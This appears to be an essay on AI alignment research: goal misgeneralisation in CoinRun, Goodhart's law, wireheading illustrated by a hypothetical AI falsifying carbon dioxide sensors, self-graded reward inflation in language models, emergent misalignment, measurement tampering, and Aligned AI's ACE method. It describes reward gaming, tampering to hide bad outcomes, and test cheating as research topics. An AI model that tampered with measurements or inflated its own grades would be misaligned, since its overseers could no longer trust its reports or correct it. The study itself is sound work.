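This is awkward for Franklin and colleagues, who stress that training data will not be enough to extend a key concept. Here one level in fifty largely supplied what was missing. The original levels already varied a great deal in layout and obstacles, but the agents lacked one particular kind of variety, which was easy to add once somebody knew what it was. The remedy also removes the need for extrapolation, since a coin in an odd place is no longer new to the agent.

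Varying the training data doesn't always fix the problem so easily. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around one corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Somebody also has to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that every training set has features that never change, such as the absence of a pandemic. An assistant trained before 2020 to arrange Alice's social life might have learned to book restaurants, and nobody at the time would have thought to include a lockdown in its training. The primer's case for concept extrapolation is strongest for surprises like this.

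### Goal misgeneralisation and Goodhart's law

The primer names three safety problems that concept extrapolation could help with. Goal misgeneralisation fits best, since CoinRun is both the standard example of it and a clear case of value splintering. The reward function was correct and the agent stayed capable, but a proxy had been correlated with the coin during training. An agent that extended "get the coin" to levels where the coin was elsewhere would have solved the problem.

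Goodhart's law fits less well as an example of splintering. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The primer explains that selecting for a proxy selects both for the true goal and for the difference between the two. The measured score is *M* = *V* + *D*, where *V* is the true value and *D* is the difference. If *V* and *D* are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an option that scores ten points above average will, on average, be only five points above average in true value. Nothing has splintered here, because *M* and *V* are as closely related as before. An AI that understood the goal perfectly but had only this measure to go by would still choose high-scoring options whose true value, on average, fell short of their scores.

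Concept extrapolation is more relevant when the pressure changes the relation, as when teachers drill pupils on last year's exam. The agent's actions then cause the change, whereas in CoinRun the researchers moved the coin. Shah and colleagues built two small games in which agents cause their own distribution shift. In one, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples than it could have.

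The other game rewards chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent learned continuously, with no separate training period. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest and got almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some trees standing. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, it wiped them out permanently. Franklin and colleagues call continual learning essential for concept extrapolation, but it did not stop this agent from clearing the forest.

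The distinction also affects testing. A developer can test an agent with the coin moved before releasing it, but when the agent itself creates the new conditions, the developer has to foresee what it will become able to do.

### The carbon dioxide sensors

The primer's example of wireheading, the third problem, is an AI whose task is to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. The AI finds that it can falsify the readings, so its reward no longer depends on achieving the goal.

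Let *c* be the true concentration and *m* the reading. The training record supports at least two reward functions:

*R*₁ = −*c* (keep the air clean)
*R*₂ = −*m* (keep the readings low)

While the sensors work, *R*₁ and *R*₂ give practically the same score. After tampering, *m* is low and *c* is not, so *R*₂ gives full marks and *R*₁ gives no credit. Nothing in the record counts against *R*₂, and it even fits slightly better than *R*₁ because the developers calculated the reward from *m*. If a faulty sensor once read too low, only *R*₂ matches that day's reward exactly. A learner that chose by fit alone would therefore prefer *R*₂, which treats tampering as a success.

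The remedy that worked for CoinRun fails here. Moving the coin away from the end of the level distinguished the two possible goals because the reward stayed with the coin. With the sensors, the reward signal is itself one of the possible goals. If the developers tamper with a sensor during training and enter a low reward by hand, they rule out "keep the readings low", but "keep the entered reward high" still fits all the training data. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes the general problem for an idealised agent. Such an agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

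An AI that extends its goal to this situation therefore needs some further rule for choosing between readings. The primer doesn't give one, although the source it cites for wireheading does. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent make two forecasts for any state of the world *s*. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will observe reward *r*. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that *r* is what the state deserves, given the agent's beliefs about what people value. The agent may take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state that could result:

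*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*) for every reward *r*

Suppose the reward is 1 for clean air and 0 for dirty air, and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that people care about the air and a 10% chance that they care about the readings. If it falsifies the readings while the air is dirty, it is almost certain that it will observe a reward of 1, so *B* is about 1, but *C* is only 0.1. Because the forecasts disagree, the rule forbids the action. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this rule ranks its actions by the states they lead to and has no incentive to falsify its evidence. Without the rule, their agent is no better than an ordinary reward-maximiser.

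The rule adapts a principle that Armstrong, who co-wrote the primer, proposed in 2015. It still depends on the agent's starting beliefs. If the agent began by believing that people wanted low readings, *C* would also be 1 and the rule would allow the tampering. A person has to choose these starting beliefs because they can't be determined from the data, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify them robustly.

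As a hint, the primer notes that a measuring system is usually much smaller than what it measures. An AI could therefore prefer the interpretation that concerns the larger thing, such as the atmosphere rather than the sensors. This rule would fail for a single vial of vaccine in a room full of monitoring equipment.

Franklin and colleagues also define wireheading loosely, as maximising "a proxy or substitute utility", which would make the CoinRun agent a wireheader. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong rejects a similar definition as too general because it would cover almost every Goodhart problem. The primer's narrower description, in which an AI takes over a small measuring channel, is more useful.

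The sensors are hypothetical, but researchers have since observed a milder, related problem. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. When the grades the models gave themselves determined their reward, those grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, most of all on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though some overconfidence could remain.

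### How trained goals carry over in language models

The X-ray classifier and the CoinRun agents are now dated examples. Each system did one narrow job, and an agent trained only on CoinRun has no information about what coins are for. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about human goals before developers start to shape its behaviour, and what it learns in one setting can generalise much further.

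The spread of trained behaviour to new settings can be harmful. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises research from 2025 on *emergent misalignment*, in which models trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to give harmful advice and deceive people in unrelated settings. The OpenAI team saw the same effect when they trained a model to give bad medical advice. Its score on general questions about alignment fell by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the 0.35 it lost on a health benchmark.

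This reverses the usual pattern in the primer's examples. The wolf classifier learns to detect snow instead of wolves, which is narrower than its makers intended. The medical training data fitted both "give bad medical advice" and "be a harmful assistant", and the model's behaviour moved a long way towards the second, broader reading. Jagadeesh and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that training selects among characters the model can already play. If so, the model's inductive bias favours whole characters over isolated habits.

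In their main experiment, they tried to put this tendency to good use. They wrote test conversations around fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains such as law and engineering. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in a model's reinforcement learning, and the reward favoured responses that showed the trait. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked, so the gains depended on rewarding the traits.

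Some of the change came from the model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday chats, up from 1.5%. Among answers where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on evaluations built from real users' data.

A second model got its 5% from health conversations alone and still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. So values can carry over to new subjects without any explicit mechanism for extending them, which the primer gives little reason to expect. But a new subject doesn't necessarily splinter a concept, since honesty means much the same to a doctor as to an engineer. The reported result closest to the moved-coin example comes from a set of programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, so passing the tests no longer means doing the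 job. The health-trained model scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating on these tasks, against 0.136 for the comparison model. Training unrelated to programming thus produced a large improvement, but the score is still less than half of the maximum.

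## The CoinRun test and the paper's reception, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, three months after the primer appeared, Aligned AI published the kind of experiment that the primer lacked. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) took an agent that had only seen the coin at the far right of a level and got it to pursue the coin in other places. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), was proprietary, so the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it worked.

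### The experiment

The team took its definition of goal misgeneralisation from the earlier study by Langosco and colleagues. Let *E* be the training levels and *E*′ the new ones, *R* the intended reward and *R*′ a proxy. Write π for the agent's behaviour and π(*R*) for the behaviour that earns the most *R*. The agent misgeneralises if there is a proxy for which

on *E*: π ≈ π(*R*′) ≈ π(*R*)
on *E*′: π ≈ π(*R*′) ≉ π(*R*)

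In CoinRun, *R* gives one point for getting the coin and *R*′ gives one point for reaching the right-hand end. The two always coincide in the training levels, so no amount of training there can separate them. The ACE agent went through five steps:

1. It trained on levels with the coin at the right and recorded which situations brought a reward. Each record held the last two images of the game, because a single image doesn't show how the player is moving, and a grey bar whose shade stood for the action taken.
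2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saved the first 50 time-steps of each. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared these new images, at most 2,500 steps' worth, with the old records and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. The agent then either pursued the average of the two candidates or showed a person a high-scoring image for each and asked which was correct.
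5. Once the person had chosen the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 time-steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

Separating the search for candidates from the choice between them follows DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier work that applied this approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

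They tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which always moves or jumps right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline is needed because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the right, so a program that has no information about coins still picks one up in more than half the levels. The standard agent's score of 59.13% is therefore no evidence that it learned to seek coins. Its small lead over the baseline could come from avoiding monsters and lava better. With the person's help, ACE beat the baseline by more than four times the standard agent's margin, and without that help by more than twice that margin.

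The agents' behaviour supports this reading of the scores. In one level, both agents passed the coin and reached the wall on the right. The standard agent kept jumping against the wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another level, monsters stood near the coin. The standard agent stayed at the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and collected it before the monsters came close.

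### How much the scores establish

With 50,000 levels, the margin of error on each score is less than half a percentage point, so chance in the choice of levels can't explain the differences. But the paper gives only one score for each agent and no results from repeated training runs, which can vary widely in reinforcement learning. It also gives no score for an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins. Such an agent might get the coin in 75% of levels or in 95%, so readers can't tell how close ACE's 71.70% comes to what training with real rewards would achieve.

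Unlike the standard agent, ACE also had 100,000 steps of practice on the new levels. This practice probably explains little of the gain, because both agents had already learned the game's obstacles and the standard agent had originally trained for 200 million steps. Testing a standard agent given the same extra practice, with a reward for moving right, would have settled the question.

The person's choice is a more serious complication. Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses "no new reward information in the new environment", but telling an agent which of two reward functions is correct gives it information about the reward. This is only a single bit, and it is much easier to provide than extra training levels with the coin moved, which Langosco and colleagues used. The 65.42% result is the only one from an agent that had no such help. That agent did well partly because a player can usually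 reach both the wall and the coin in the same level. Averaging the two candidate reward functions would be less useful if one were the opposite of the other.

One bit is enough only when there are two candidates, and choosing among eight takes at least three yes-or-no answers. A person can choose the right candidate only if it is on the list and recognisable from the images. The paper says ACE will eventually make the choice itself, but leaves that to later work.

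These results all come from one game, and they can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues because the two teams scored their agents differently. According to a footnote, one of the earlier study's authors confirmed the difference in baseline and considered the new scoring reasonable. This gives the measure some outside support, but it isn't a replication of the result. Other researchers could not have rerun ACE from the published description.

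### The press and the forum

Aligned AI presented the result as a breakthrough in a press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, which claimed that ACE "figures out to go for the coin, even without new reward information", as a human would. The release doesn't mention that a human had picked the coin for the best-scoring agent. In the same release, Gorman went well beyond platform games, describing the benchmark as the "linchpin" for cars that could drive from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never seen.

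Kahn (2023), in the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says...* of 28 September, compared ACE's 72% with 59% for "the previous best AI software". The 59% came from an ordinary agent that Aligned AI had trained for comparison. Kahn also left out the person's choice of objective, and wrote that ACE tests which of its two objectives best accounts for the new data. The new levels contained no rewards, so their data could show that two objectives were possible but not which one the designers intended.

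The article is more cautious about the value of the result, which it makes conditional on real-world testing. It also reports that ACE needed 50 examples of levels with the coin in different places, which limits its practical use. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with half as many and that the aim was to need none, so that an AI would find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. Kahn's example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk, a situation a car has to handle correctly the first time.

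At the time of the article, the company had raised $730,000 from early investors at a valuation of $24 million, and a patent on ACE was pending. These commercial interests may explain why it kept the algorithm secret. One of the two replies to Armstrong's forum post announcing the result asked what ACE was.

The other reply argued that the problem might largely solve itself. The reader thought AI becomes extremely dangerous at about the point where it can do science reliably, because it could then improve itself. A scientist has to notice when a concept has stopped working, list possible replacements and design experiments to choose between them. An AI with these skills would see the first misplaced coin and realise that its goal could be the coin or the right-hand wall. It would give the two roughly equal weight, then try each or ask somebody. If it lacked these skills, it would misgeneralise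 but be much less dangerous, unless it was superhumanly persuasive or somebody gave it control of weapons.

The argument makes it plausible that capable AIs will be good at finding candidate goals, perhaps better than a special-purpose algorithm. But one of the two proposed experiments would fail in CoinRun, since an agent that tried each goal in the new levels would get no reward either way. The other experiment is to ask somebody, which an AI will do only if it already wants to do what its designers meant. If training has given an agent the goal of reaching the wall, it could become an excellent scientist, work out that its designers had wanted the coin, and still head for the wall.

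ACE avoids this difficulty in CoinRun because the team retrained the agent on the reward function the person had chosen. The retraining changed what the agent pursued, and the agent could not resist it.

### Who has cited the primer

The CoinRun paper cites the primer once, for the definition of concept extrapolation. This is a self-citation, since Gorman and Armstrong co-wrote both papers. No other paper appears to cite the primer, although searches by title can miss citations. Nobody outside the group seems to have built on the primer, tested its claims or argued against it in print.

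Even the primer's own group has not cited it consistently. Daniels and colleagues, again including Gorman and Armstrong, published a version of ACE in 2025. Their 88 references include Armstrong's 2020 forum post on model splintering but neither the primer nor the CoinRun paper.

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) reached a similar position in *Concept Alignment*, drawing on philosophy and cognitive science. They argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. None of their 69 references is to the primer, but they mention a classifier that learned to call snow "wolf", which is close to the primer's example of wolves and foxes. They also discuss the Uber car, which they say lacked the concept of crossing a street outside a crosswalk.

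Rane and colleagues start from a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Rane and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's fluent English doesn't prove that it means what people mean by the same words. The primer addresses a narrower problem. A rabbit and its undetached parts always appear together, so confusing them may never matter in practice. But a coin can be placed away from the right-hand end of a level, and the agent's behaviour then shows which of the two it had learned to pursue.

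The two groups also have different goals. Rane and colleagues want AI systems to understand concepts as people do now. They would connect words to sight, touch and other senses, study how children learn concepts, and let people and machines correct misunderstandings as they talk. One of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, although both contain the same amount. In the primer's terms, the child has learned height as a proxy for quantity, and the proxy fails when the glasses differ in width. Adults can teach the child about volume because they already have the right concept. Franklin and colleagues also consider cases such as the definition of death, where a change in the world means that adults need a new concept too.

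The wider idea of concept extrapolation has received more attention than the paper, most of it before the paper was published. The podcast AXRP devoted an episode to the idea in September 2022. Two surveys of alignment plans from the same year, one by Nate Soares and one by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, link to Aligned AI's HappyFaces benchmark. People who wanted to discuss the idea could already reply to Armstrong's forum posts, which were longer and more technical than the primer.

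### The published version of ACE

Unlike the CoinRun paper, the 2025 paper explained an algorithm. Daniels and colleagues describe ACE as a way of training classifiers, and their tests don't include CoinRun. Like DivDis, ACE trains two output heads, but it trains them to disagree confidently on only a few examples, whereas DivDis pushes them towards statistical independence over the whole unlabelled set.

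The user first sets a lower bound on how often each kind of conflict occurs. With 100 unlabelled pictures and a bound of 5%, ACE finds the five that are already the most likely to be a 0 according to the first head and a 1 according to the second. For each of these pictures *x*, it adds the penalty

−log *p*₁(0 | *x*) − log *p*₂(1 | *x*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two heads assign. If these are 0.6 and 0.7, the penalty is about 0.87, and it falls to zero as both approach 1. ACE does the same for the opposite conflict and leaves the other pictures alone.

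Daniels and colleagues prove that a perfect pair of classifiers incurs no penalty as long as the bounds are no higher than the true rates. If only three pictures show a conflict, a bound of five forces two ordinary pictures into the group, and the pair then incurs a penalty for correct answers. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the perfect pair, because other pairs may also avoid the penalty. For example, two classifiers can disagree about an irrelevant feature and still label the training data correctly.

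A bound can also be too low. On a bird-sorting task where the training data contained a few exceptions to the usual background, ACE with a total bound of 50% got 70.9% right on the worst-handled combination of bird and background. With a bound of 10% it got 53.9%, hardly better than the 51.1% from ordinary training. DivDis got 67.7%, though its results varied more between runs. The team suggests trying many bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This worked fairly well, but they chose the cut-off for "noticeably" using the right answers, which a real user wouldn't have.

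They also tested ACE on *measurement tampering*, which resembles the primer's example of the carbon dioxide sensors. The training set contains trustworthy cases, in which the measurements always match what happened. In a second set, an agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome, and about 10% of the apparent successes are fake. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones. They started from two small language models, one for each of two datasets.

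In this task, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the measurements can be wrong only by showing a good outcome when the real one is bad. When the two heads disagree, the one that predicts a bad outcome must therefore be right, and unlike in CoinRun, nobody has to choose between them. On a dataset about guarding a diamond in a vault, ACE's AUC was within one percentage point of the best method's. On a dataset of generated stories, ACE also trailed the best method but clearly beat DivDis and the simpler baselines. The best method looked for signs of tampering in the suspect measurements, which ACE did not use. Daniels and colleagues therefore suggest that ACE could be useful against an agent skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt.

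These are better tests of concept extrapolation than CoinRun because they have published methods, several datasets and results averaged over repeated runs. They test whether a system can find the intended concept, but not whether an agent can be made to pursue it. Armstrong's 2026 forum posts discuss that problem under the name "value generalisation".
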